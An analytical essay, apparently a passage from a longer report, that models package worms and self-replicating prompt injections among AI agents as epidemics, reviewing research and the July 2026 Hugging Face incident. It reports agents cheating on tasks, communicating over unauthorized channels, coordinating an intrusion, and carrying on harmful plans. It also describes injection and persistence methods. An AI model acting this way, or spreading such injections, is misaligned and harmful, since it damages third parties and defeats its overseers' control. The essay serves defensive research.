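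In September 2025, a worm named Shai-Hulud spread through a package registry. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes how the worm stole a publishing token, found every package the token could change, and published new versions containing itself. It could then infect the packages of any developer who installed one of those versions. The worm spreads only when a package is installed, but automated build systems install packages without anyone deciding to.

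Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, some of them from CrowdStrike. A week later, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) put the number at more than 500. The second wave began with uploads between 21 and 23 November. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 packages that together had more than 20 million downloads a week. This version could also destroy data if it found no secrets to steal, according to mnemonic's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 supply chain campaign rapidly spreading through npm packages and GitHub*.

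These counts do not show how far the worm spread between developers, because one token can give access to hundreds of packages. According to mnemonic, the November worm put stolen data in more than 25,000 GitHub repositories belonging to hundreds of users. The number of users is probably the better measure of infected hosts, and it suggests that the worm did spread between developers.

The evidence is weaker for August 2026. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) traces hundreds of infected packages to one compromised account. If that account could publish most of them, the attack was closer to parallel exploitation than to an epidemic. The size of the wave is also uncertain. *Крупнейшая хакерская атака 2026 года* (Antipov, 2026) reported 1,000 packages on 4 August, but *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm* (Antipov, 2026) gave 444 twelve days later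 for what appears to be the same wave. Both headlines mention 2 billion downloads, which measures the packages' popularity, not how many people installed an infected version.

A package worm has an epidemic threshold too. Suppose that v machines with a usable token install an infected package each hour, that each token opens g more packages, and that the registry removes an infected version after t hours. Then

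R0 = v × g × t

With one such installation every 20 hours and ten packages per token, R0 falls below 1 if the registry removes infected versions in less than two hours. Popular packages raise v and developers with many packages raise g, so npm has hubs that a randomly scanning worm lacks. The registry can protect those hubs first, and it can remove an infected version for everyone at once.

TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm* records that the infected packages were removed after the first wave and that npm tightened its publishing rules. npm also set 9 December as the deadline for revoking an older type of token. Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025) notes that the second wave arrived two weeks before that deadline.

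The attackers then found ways around these measures. In February 2026, a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE published 19 npm packages with names resembling those of popular packages. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malicious code waited 48 to 96 hours on a developer's machine before trying to spread, but started immediately on automated build systems. The delay slows the worm but makes it harder for a developer to trace the infection to the package that caused it.

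On 11 May 2026, a group called TeamPCP infected packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript tools, with a worm, without first stealing a token. The group tampered with files that TanStack's automated release system reused, then took short-lived credentials from that system's memory. The infected versions therefore passed a check meant to prove where a package came from. The worm soon reached packages linked to Mistral AI, UiPath and others. If somebody revoked the stolen token, which is the standard response to a theft, the worm wiped the victim's home directory.

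The next day the worm's source code appeared on GitHub, according to Akamai, much as Mirai's had in 2016. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the security company Aikido found a known version of the worm in four new npm releases in September, after a gap of 111 days. The worm family was still active during that gap, which includes the August wave. Because researchers had already documented this version, its reappearance suggests that npm's checks still missed known code. By October, Trent (2026) considered such attacks ordinary in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*.

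## 2024 to 2026: worms run by language models and worms that infect AI agents

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, matter for software diversity in two ways. An attacker can use a language model to run a worm and work out a new attack for each machine. A worm can also spread among language models themselves. People increasingly use these models as AI agents, which read messages and files and act through tools such as email and a command line, and one agent can pass harmful text to another.

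### A worm that works out its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (June 2026), describes a worm that has no fixed set of exploits. Its language model examines each machine for likely vulnerabilities and writes an attack to fit. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it, and it runs on a single graphics processor (GPU). Because the worm doesn't depend on an AI company's service, no company could stop it by closing an account.

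Guan and colleagues released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The machines ran many versions of Linux and Windows Server, and some stood in for small internet-connected devices. Each had at least one planted weakness. The weaknesses were published software flaws, including the one that WannaCry and NotPetya used, and mistakes such as default passwords and faulty settings.

Over 15 seven-day runs, the worm gained full control of an average of 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and installed working copies of itself on 20.4 (62%). The paper gives the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 is 73.8% of the 31.3 flaws the worm identified.

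Most of the worm's 954 attempts failed. It gained control of a machine in 36% of them and produced a new copy in 32%. The published success rate of 44% excludes attempts in which the worm misdiagnosed the flaw. Most failures after a correct diagnosis came from mistakes in the attack code. The worm still took over most of the network because other copies returned to the difficult machines and tried something else.

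### Different software as a defense

For an ordinary worm, N counts the hosts with one particular flaw or one of a few. For this worm, N counts every host with any weakness that the model can find and exploit. If a share v of hosts has such a weakness, and the worm succeeds on a share s of those, it can infect a share

m = v × s

of all hosts, however many different programs they run. Using several products no longer protects anyone unless the model is bad at attacking some of them. There were differences of this kind. The worm's attempts succeeded in 63% to 72% of cases in its two best categories, which consisted largely of attacks on Linux services, and in 34% to 49% for web applications, Windows and stolen credentials. Repeated attempts make such differences matter less.

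The experiment measured only s, because the planted weaknesses made v equal to 1. If only one machine in ten had an exploitable weakness, then at the same s the worm would infect about two of the 33 machines and spend much of its time attacking the others. The network also had no antivirus software, active firewall or monitoring, and every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues call this layout a worst case. However, they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, which a criminal would probably add.

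Patching still protects a machine if it removes every weakness the worm can use, but defenders have less time to do it. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm received public information about these flaws while running and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

Unlike Nimda and Conficker, Guan and colleagues' worm ran on both Windows and Linux, but it needed GPUs. Copies on machines without a GPU queried a model running elsewhere. In the main experiment, the researchers supplied a shared pool of GPUs for this, so those runs did not test whether the worm could set up its own. In a separate test, it did so in 22 of 32 attempts.

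*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, tested this step on a chain of three machines, each with a different kind of weakness. The model broke into a machine and copied its own files there, and the new copy attacked the next machine. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one GPU, had a success rate of 33%. The older models Opus 4 and GPT-5 had success rates of 6% and 0%.

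The worm was slow by the standards of 2003, taking about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Growth from one infected machine to half of the 33 in five days corresponds to an average K of 0.7 a day. At that rate, owners could keep the outbreak below the epidemic threshold by cleaning and patching each infected machine within about 35 hours, compared with 33 minutes for Code Red. The actual limit is probably shorter, since the number of infected machines rose fastest at the start. Faster models would shorten it further.

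### Prompt injection

An attacker can also take over an AI agent without breaking into the machine it runs on. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, the attacker places text in that material and the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a web page could contain a hidden command to send the user's emails to a stranger.

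In prompt injection, as in a buffer overflow, incoming data ends up acting as instructions. No simple length check can prevent it, because ordinary language has no fixed boundary between instructions and information. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) calls the problem a "frontier security challenge", and Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that it is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

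A self-replicating prompt is an injection that also makes the agent pass the injection on to other agents. Researchers demonstrated several in 2024. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Agent Smith used a manipulated image that spread between agents as they interacted in pairs, and Prompt Infection used text. A third, Morris II, spread through email assistants that stored incoming mail and drew on it when writing new messages. All three demonstrations used simulations or simplified test systems.

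Infection by text involves chance. The same model may refuse an instruction on one occasion and follow it on the next, so a host is not simply vulnerable or immune. If an infected agent meets k clean agents per unit of time and infects each with probability p, the growth rate is

K = k × p

Experiments can measure p, but the number of contacts, k, depends on how people use their agents, and experiments so far have had to assume or simulate it.

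### AgentWorm

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to its owner's files, command line and messaging services. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. An OpenClaw agent reads a set of instruction files every time it starts. The worm gets the agent to add the worm's text to one of these files, so the infection survives a restart.

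In each of 2,250 trials, an infected agent tried to infect a clean one through a web page, an add-on or a direct message. The infected agent had up to three attempts of eight exchanges each. Zhang and colleagues counted a success only if the clean agent stored the text, carried out a test action after restarting and passed the text on. This happened in 63% of trials. The success rate was 82% for add-ons, 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages.

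Success also depended on the model. The last two columns below show the measured success rate multiplied by an assumed number of contacts per cycle, where a cycle is one round of interaction with other agents.

| Model | Successful trials | New infections per cycle, 5 contacts | New infections per cycle, 1 contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 4.2 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
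| GLM-5 | 56% | 2.8 | 0.56 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 2.8 | 0.56 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 2.0 | 0.40 |

Zhang and colleagues report an R0 of 2.0 to 4.2. They call five contacts a conservative figure but did not measure how many new agents an OpenClaw agent meets. They also do not say how many hours a cycle lasts, so readers cannot convert R0 into a doubling time.

The figure is also a growth rate, K, rather than a reproduction number, because it leaves out how long an infection lasts. With one contact per cycle, K is below 1 for every model, but the worm could still spread if agents stayed infected for many cycles. Agents do stay infected unless somebody cleans them. In 90 trials with five restarts each, no agent removed the worm's text by itself.

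The ratio does work as an R0 when it accounts for owners cleaning infected agents. With five contacts, it is 21 to 32 if owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, and 1.6 to 2.4 if they clean half. The outbreak dies out with one contact and the average success rate of 63% if owners clean half of the infected agents per cycle.

Zhang and colleagues predict near-total infection of 40,000 agents running Minimax-M2.5 after about five cycles in one passage and after seven to eight in another. If each infected agent causes 4.2 new infections per cycle, one infected agent leads to only about 3,800 infected agents after five cycles, so the longer estimate is more plausible for an outbreak that starts from a single host.

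Zhang and colleagues also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops, the experiment's limit. Chains that used add-ons averaged 4.8 hops and those that used web pages averaged 4.1, because the text stayed the same from agent to agent. Chains that used direct messages averaged 3.0, because each agent rewrote the message and the instructions became weaker and vaguer. These chains seem to have used only Minimax-M2.5, the easiest model to infect.

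One OpenClaw setting stopped the worm completely by running the agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose changes disappear when the session ends. The worm's text therefore never reaches the permanent instruction files. Zhang and colleagues found 50 backed-up or active configurations on GitHub, and none had the setting switched on. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but a protection that owners must switch on themselves will probably remain rare.

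### Infection through shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus*, a study published in September 2026, examines assistants that, unlike the agents in *AgentWorm*, never talk to one another. Each assistant works for one person and has its own memory. If Alice's assistant reads an infected report, it may store the attack in memory and later include it in a document for Bob, whose assistant then reads the document.

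The researchers simulated 36 settings with 3 to 12 people each. Half were workplaces, such as a customer support team, and half were private, such as friends planning social gatherings. They ran each setting twice with each of four models, and all assistants in a run used the same model.

| Model | Assistants that stored the attacker's goal | Assistants that could also pass it on | Runs that reached a fourth hop |
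|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 76% |

The range of 38% to 98% measures the harm, because an assistant that has stored the goal may act on it. The second column is the better count of infected hosts for an epidemic model. Many runs ended while the attack was still spreading, so the chains could have grown longer.

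The attack relied on a server that the attacker controlled. Infected assistants sent new documents to the server, which restored the full text of the attack before returning them. Without the server, the text degraded with each hop. *Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that the assistants still do the copying, because they have to remember the goal and contact the server on their own. But defenders can block the server, as they could Mirai's loader. An assistant that may contact only approved addresses cannot use it.

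The researchers estimated a reproduction number from 12 larger simulations, each with 30 assistants and three infected documents at the start. The attack reached 60% to 100% of the assistants, and assistants that were infected early each went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average.

This estimate is better supported than the one for AgentWorm, because the researchers traced who had infected whom. But the workflows they designed largely determined the result. Assistants that read an infected document adopted the goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected. R0 would be higher if people shared more documents than the simulated users did, and it might also be higher in a longer simulation with more people.

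Transmission was also very uneven. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, while the most infectious fifth caused 69% of all transmissions. The three that infected the most others were each the most widely read in their run, so checking the most widely shared documents first would prevent much of the spread.

Infected documents also keep an outbreak going. In one run, a single document kept infecting readers for 41 time steps. It infected 14 assistants directly and, counting onward spread, accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory therefore does not protect it for long while infected documents circulate, just as Mirai could reinfect a camera after a reboot.

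### Does it matter whether agents share a model?

The herd immunity share, 1 − 1/R0, varies widely between the estimates for AI agents.

| Outbreak | R0 | Immune share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared documents, 30 assistants | 1.3 to 2.1 | 23% to 52% |
| AgentWorm, 5 contacts, half cleaned per cycle | 1.6 to 2.4 | 37% to 58% |
| AgentWorm, 5 contacts, 5% cleaned per cycle | 21 to 32 | 95% to 97% |
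| Code Red, cleaned after a day | 43 | 98% |

If R0 is about 2, having just a few competing products that use different models could stop an outbreak, which was never a realistic defense against Code Red. But this works only if text that infects one model fails on the others.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* does not show whether mixing models would slow the spread, because the researchers tuned the attack separately for each model and never mixed models in a run. If four models had equal shares of the assistants and each attack text worked on only one model, R0 would fall to a quarter of its value, or 0.3 to 0.5, and the attack would die out. If one text worked equally well on all four, mixing them would not lower R0.

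The tuning effort suggests that the models differ considerably. GPT-5.6 Luna required 4,002 test jobs before the attack spread reliably enough. The researchers stopped tuning the attack for Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point it reached a second assistant in about a fifth of cases, and they warn that it might have succeeded with a larger budget. An attacker could also put texts for several models into one document, much as earlier worms carried several exploits.

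AgentWorm suggests that mixing models would give little protection, since the same set of texts worked to some extent on all five models. If the five were equally common and each agent had five contacts, an infected agent would cause about 3.1 new infections per cycle, which is the average for the five models. An owner would gain more protection by choosing the most resistant model than by choosing an unusual one.

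The results in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lie between these two. The researchers had a language model rewrite self-spreading texts over many rounds and kept the versions that spread best. Texts that asked agents to perform an action, developed on Claude Haiku 4.5, usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash, a model from a different company. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, though it comes from the same company as Haiku, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. A population can therefore include immune agents even if several of its models share a weakness, and knowing which company made each model would not reveal which agents are immune.

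Papadopoulos and colleagues expect that a text would be less likely to keep its meaning in a mixed population, but they do not test this in their main experiments. A direct test would be to release the same text into a uniform population and a mixed one and compare the results. *AgentWorm* and *Share-Borne AI Virus* do not include such a comparison either.

### Agents that cure one another

Immune agents can also help infected ones recover, which machines running different software did not do for those infected by Code Red. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph warning of self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions, the agent became almost completely immune, and in many cases it persuaded the infected agent to delete the text.

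Suppose that a share m of agents is susceptible and the rest have the warning. An infected agent with k contacts per cycle infects kmp others, and defended agents cure it at a rate of k(1 − m)u, where u is the chance of a cure per meeting. If nobody else cleans it, then

R0 = m p / ((1 − m) u)

How often agents meet does not affect whether an outbreak dies out, because more meetings bring more cures as well as more infections. In the experiments, an agent with the text in its standing instructions infected the next one about 55% of the time. If a defended agent cured an infected one 20% of the time, the outbreak would die out once fewer than 27% of agents were susceptible. The 20% is invented, since Papadopoulos and colleagues do not give a cure rate.

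Warnings did much less against AgentWorm. The strongest one that Zhang and colleagues tested, which told agents not to change their own files on an outsider's instructions, reduced successful infections from 65% to 37%. Their tests used different models, allowed repeated attempts and included add-ons among the attacks, against which the warnings were least effective. Their warnings also did not specifically describe self-spreading text. A short warning is worth adding because it takes little effort, but owners cannot rely on it alone.

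Cowpox, a defense against Agent Smith, has some agents distribute a harmless sample that protects others and helps infected ones recover. This cure spreads from agent to agent, much like Welchia, the worm meant to remove Blaster. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) compares defenses on four models. Without a defense, Agent Smith infected every agent on all four. Cowpox slowed it, and the paper's own method prevented the spread. The Cowpox experiments include a mixed population, but they were designed to test the cure.

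### The program around the model

Many different models can run in the same framework, the program that gives a model its tools and memory. *AgentWorm* and *Share-Borne AI Virus* both used OpenClaw, and Papadopoulos and colleagues modelled their test system on it. Agents in all three could change files that affected their later behaviour. In *Mind Viruses*, infected agents that had saved the infectious text in a file that loaded automatically at every start spread it to the next agent 55% of the time. The rate was 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere, mostly because they forgot to pass it on.

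Switching to a different framework gave more protection than switching to several of the other models. Zhang and colleagues tried AgentWorm on Hermes Agent, an independently developed framework. The original attack failed because Hermes scans add-ons and does not load their full instructions at every start. After the researchers adapted the attack, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the same route and model on OpenClaw.

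The researchers conclude that the weakness belongs to the general design of such agents rather than to one product. The result supports this, but it also shows that an attacker would need a separate version for each framework, as Morris needed separate files for the VAX and the Sun-3. Two companies whose agents use different models could still have the same instruction files and default settings. Shared defaults can also help defenders, since one change to OpenClaw's default sandbox settings would protect new installations whichever model they used.

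### What has happened outside experiments

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts that appeared there within 72 hours and contained prompt injections aimed at AI readers. The count does not show how many agents followed the instructions, or how many of the posts told agents to copy them.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading text on Moltbook, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. They also built a local imitation of the site, where the method that had worked in direct conversations failed. Agents trusted posts less than private messages, and unrelated posts distracted them. Even when a post infected one agent, that agent's posts were too diluted to infect others. Only a hybrid that also used a conventional malicious script had moderate success,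 and only on Gemini 3 Flash.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that self-replicating prompt injections had emerged while it was training its models against attacks. According to the summary of the report in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the injections copied themselves into emails and files, and through several hops of messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The tools were all simulated, and OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation. The finding matters because researchers had set out to create all the other self-replicating prompts described here.

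Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes another OpenAI report. When an agent runs out of room for text, it summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. OpenAI caught some models in training writing prompt injections into these summaries. This is persistence rather than contagion, because the injected text affects the same agent's later work. A self-replicating prompt also needs persistence to survive between contacts.

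Agents may also pass on harmful plans that no attacker has written. Wu and colleagues studied this after incidents such as the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI found that its models had communicated through unauthorized channels. They gave agents another agent's unfinished work, which was already heading towards a prohibited action. Depending on the set-up, 40% to 95% of the agents carried out the action, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. Wu and colleagues supplied the unsafe work themselves, so the experiment measures p for a single contact and does not show an outbreak.

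They also checked whether agents in separate tests could reach one another. In one widely available testing program, two supposedly independent environments could exchange data over a network connection that the program set up by default. Agents can therefore have contacts that their owners never intended, which makes k even harder to estimate.

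## Would a flaw shared by AI models spread, or be exploited everywhere at once?

Many products and agents run on the same AI model, so an attacker who finds a text that defeats the model can send it to all of them directly and may not need a worm. This would be parallel exploitation, as with Log4Shell and React2Shell. But the text could also spread by itself, because agents read what other agents write. The difference matters because, of the two, only contagion has an epidemic threshold.

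### The case for parallel exploitation

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers and uses the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, to answer millions of users. An attacker can open an ordinary account, try texts until one works, and then send that text to other people's agents.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a test of this approach. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, and its target was an agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent and then attacked the real one directly, without needing to go through any other agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

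Parallel exploitation can also work at success rates far too low for contagion. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed against its model GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.05% of the time. If self-replicating prompts had the same success rate, an infected agent would have to reach 2,000 others, on average, to infect one, so almost any outbreak would die out. But an attacker who sent one such prompt to a million agents would take over about 500.

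An average failure rate of 0.05% may also mean that one text in 2,000 works every time and the others never do. In that case, an attacker who finds that text can take over all million agents.

### How far attacks and errors carry over between models

The best-known early evidence of shared flaws is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The researchers used open-weight models to find strings of odd-looking text that made a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, whose weights the researchers could not see, but rarely on Claude 2. In the 2026 experiments with self-replicating prompts, some texts also worked on several companies' models, while other models resisted them almost completely.

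AI models also share ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On four-option questions, models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

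An attacker can exploit such mistakes without a prompt injection. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave models from three companies a share position to manage and showed them a fake headline. All three sold everything, and did so again after reading the false press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 agents that made decisions as these models did, the headline caused a crash in every run. The agents all read the headline and sold within the same decision cycle, without passing it on to one another.

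The simulated market also produced something closer to contagion. Without any attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%, because each sale lowered the price the others were reacting to.

### The case for contagion

As with machines behind a firewall, an attacker cannot reach every agent directly. An agent inside a company may read only messages and documents from colleagues, so another agent there would have to pass on the attacker's text.

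The flaw is also hard to patch. Log4j's developers could remove the feature that Log4Shell exploited, but an agent that followed no written instructions would be useless, and a request from a colleague's agent may be legitimate. Developers can train a model to judge better which instructions to follow, but they cannot give it a complete list of the harmful ones.

Wang and Saxena argue that even resistant models are open to outbreaks. Using published success rates for injections hidden in material that agents read, they calculate that one compromised agent could start an outbreak through a channel with ten readers, even with the most resistant leading model in a set of tests called LivePI. If each reader sees the text once, an outbreak in such a channel would require more than 10% of attempts to succeed, which is over 200 times the 0.05% success rate that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol. The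 LivePI and OpenAI rates come from different kinds of attack, and OpenAI was testing its own model, so neither is a general infection rate.

### Hardening, limits on tools and different deployments

With no patch available, OpenAI uses more training. It trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models against one another, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack, "fake chain-of-thought", worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the model's normal abilities did not suffer.

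Much of this evidence comes from GPT-Red, the same attacker the model trained against. GPT-Red is a strong attacker that broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of an earlier contest, compared with 13% for human testers. But a different attacker could find texts that GPT-Red missed, and any remaining weakness would again be common to all users of the model.

Limits outside the model can help even when an attack on the model succeeds. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a mechanism that froze orders without input from the model, together with hard limits on losses, prevented both the crash from the fake headline and the further fall caused by selling. The trading pause that US exchanges use did not start in any of 300 runs with the headline. Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents, and none describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the model.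 Limits outside the model work against both contagion and parallel exploitation because they do not depend on how the text reached the agent.

Agents with the same weights can behave very differently, because companies give them different instructions, tools and checks. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would attack computer infrastructure. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

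The number of agents that a text can take over, N, is therefore smaller than the number running the model. N for Slammer likewise excluded copies of the database engine that were not listening on the network. But N is closer to the number running the model if companies all keep the same default settings.

### Central repair and copies that nobody can recall

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI completed the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, which took about a day.

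Nobody had attacked GPT-4o, but because OpenAI controlled the model centrally, the fault reached users without any contact between them, as in the CrowdStrike outage. Central control also let OpenAI remove the fault without users having to install anything. By contrast, only about a third of the machines that Code Red had infected had the patch when the worm returned almost two weeks later.

Replacing a model does not clear agents' memories or infected documents, so a new model that is also susceptible can catch the attack again.

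Developers cannot recall an open-weight model. They can publish a corrected version, but each operator has to install it, and anyone who has modified the model has to correct their own version separately. If operators replaced flawed copies as slowly as owners removed Conficker, half would still be in use after about 18 months.

Attackers can also test texts on their own copy of an open-weight model as often as they like, and the developer can't see the tests or stop them by closing accounts. However, operators of these models have some protection against faulty updates, because a new version affects only those who install it.

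### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's own agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the attack. Nearly all the agents ran the same model, so the incident might show whether this behaviour spreads from agent to agent or arises separately in many copies.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret code. The agents were supposed to work separately, but on 8 July one left a message that others could read, and this grew into a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board by 13 July and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran one internal research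 model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

The board's growth did not look like an epidemic curve. After three hours, 53 agents had posted, which would mean a doubling time of about half an hour if growth was exponential, but after six hours only 76 had. Many more joined after OpenAI started further groups of agents on 10 and 11 July. Agents often came across the board while looking for ways to cheat on their tasks, so the pattern was more like people getting ill from the same contaminated well than infecting one another.

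On 11 July, one agent found a method that worked and another posted a reproduction of it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose rapidly from about 20% to more than 90%. Some agents gave the others' behaviour as a reason. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." OpenAI describes another that hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

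### Imitation or common cause?

The agents had much in common before they communicated. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. Many copies of this model could therefore have responded in the same way to an apparently impossible task.

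Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives stated in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. Of these, 97 wanted access to, or information about, the program that would score their work, 25 had an assignment from another agent or were dividing up work, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

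Most agents already had their flags but believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. It did not, so the attack could not improve their scores. Some agents had taken this mistaken belief from a common source, a published paper about ExploitGym, but agents also spread it by repeating it to one another on the board.

The agents also invented some of the same things independently. One set up a mailbox on the board, and about five hours later another did the same, apparently without knowing about the first. Later, an agent saw a mailbox that was seven minutes old and copied the idea. Someone who only counted mailboxes could not tell the inventions from the copy.

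The record lacks a comparison group that could help separate imitation from common cause. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion or use of the board. These transcripts do not show how many of the other agents tried to attack Hugging Face on their own. Even with that number, the comparison would be imperfect, because agents already looking for ways to cheat were more likely to find the board.

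The investigators also could not run the research model themselves, and their work did not cover its training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with a control group, which the incident lacked. Populations of agents recommended songs based on their titles and lyrics. Some agents could see how often earlier ones had recommended each song, while the control group, 1,440 agents for each model, could not. With all 13 models, seeing the counts shifted recommendations away from the control group's choices. When the songs were in random order, the average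 shift was about nine times as large as in a similar experiment with people. More capable models were less susceptible.

The control group used the same model and songs, so the agents' shared tendencies cannot explain the difference. This makes it more plausible that the agents that attacked Hugging Face imitated one another, although recommending a song does not require breaking any rules.

A smaller experiment illustrates how shared tendencies can look like influence. In *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026), three agents running the same model evaluated one another's work. The measured influence was stronger when all three had neutral instructions than when their instructions gave them different preferences. Liu attributes this difference to tendencies the agents share because they run the same model, but three agents are too few to support a general conclusion.

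### The Tencent experiment

Wu and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, list three ways the agents could have come to use the same board: an unnoticed channel between them, shared information in their tasks, or independent discovery. They conclude that the agents' use of the same board is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Their own experiment tested only whether an agent will continue a harmful plan already under way, and 40% to 95% did. A modified Qwen model, which refused fewer harmful requests than usual, wrote the start of a plan for each of 20 tasks, stopping after it had proposed a prohibited action but before carrying it out. The tested model then received this plan, presented as its own earlier work, with the instruction "Continue". For comparison, it also received a normal task and a direct request for the same harmful action.

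| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Harmful plan under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

The table gives the share of runs in which the model carried out the prohibited action. The plan made almost no difference for Qwen, because it usually obeyed the direct request as well. The other three models were much more likely to continue a harmful plan than to start one on request. One Qwen-based model wrote all the plans, and they also worked on other companies' models.

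The plan's final proposed action seems to have been especially important. When Wu and colleagues cut the plans off about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, DeepSeek never carried out the prohibited action. But it ran out of time or left the task unfinished rather than completing it safely, so the 0% rate does not show that it recognised the danger.

These results do not settle what happened in July. The tested models received the plan as their own earlier work, not as a message from another agent, and they may respond differently to a peer. Each percentage comes from only 20 runs. Wu and colleagues calculate that finding no harmful actions in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. At that rate, 1,400 of 10,000 agents would act harmfully, twice the number that attacked Hugging Face. The models and tasks were different, so this is not an estimate for the incident.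 But a low rate of harm on normal tasks does not rule out that hundreds of agents would have acted independently.

The most plausible explanation is that imitation and a common cause both played a part. Many agents were ready to cheat because they ran the same model and had impossible tasks, and through the board they found the same target at the same time. Hundreds of agents probably would not have attacked one company within a day unless they were sharing their discoveries. But agents that ran another model, or had tasks they could solve, might have read the same messages and done nothing. Even on the board, a few agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical."

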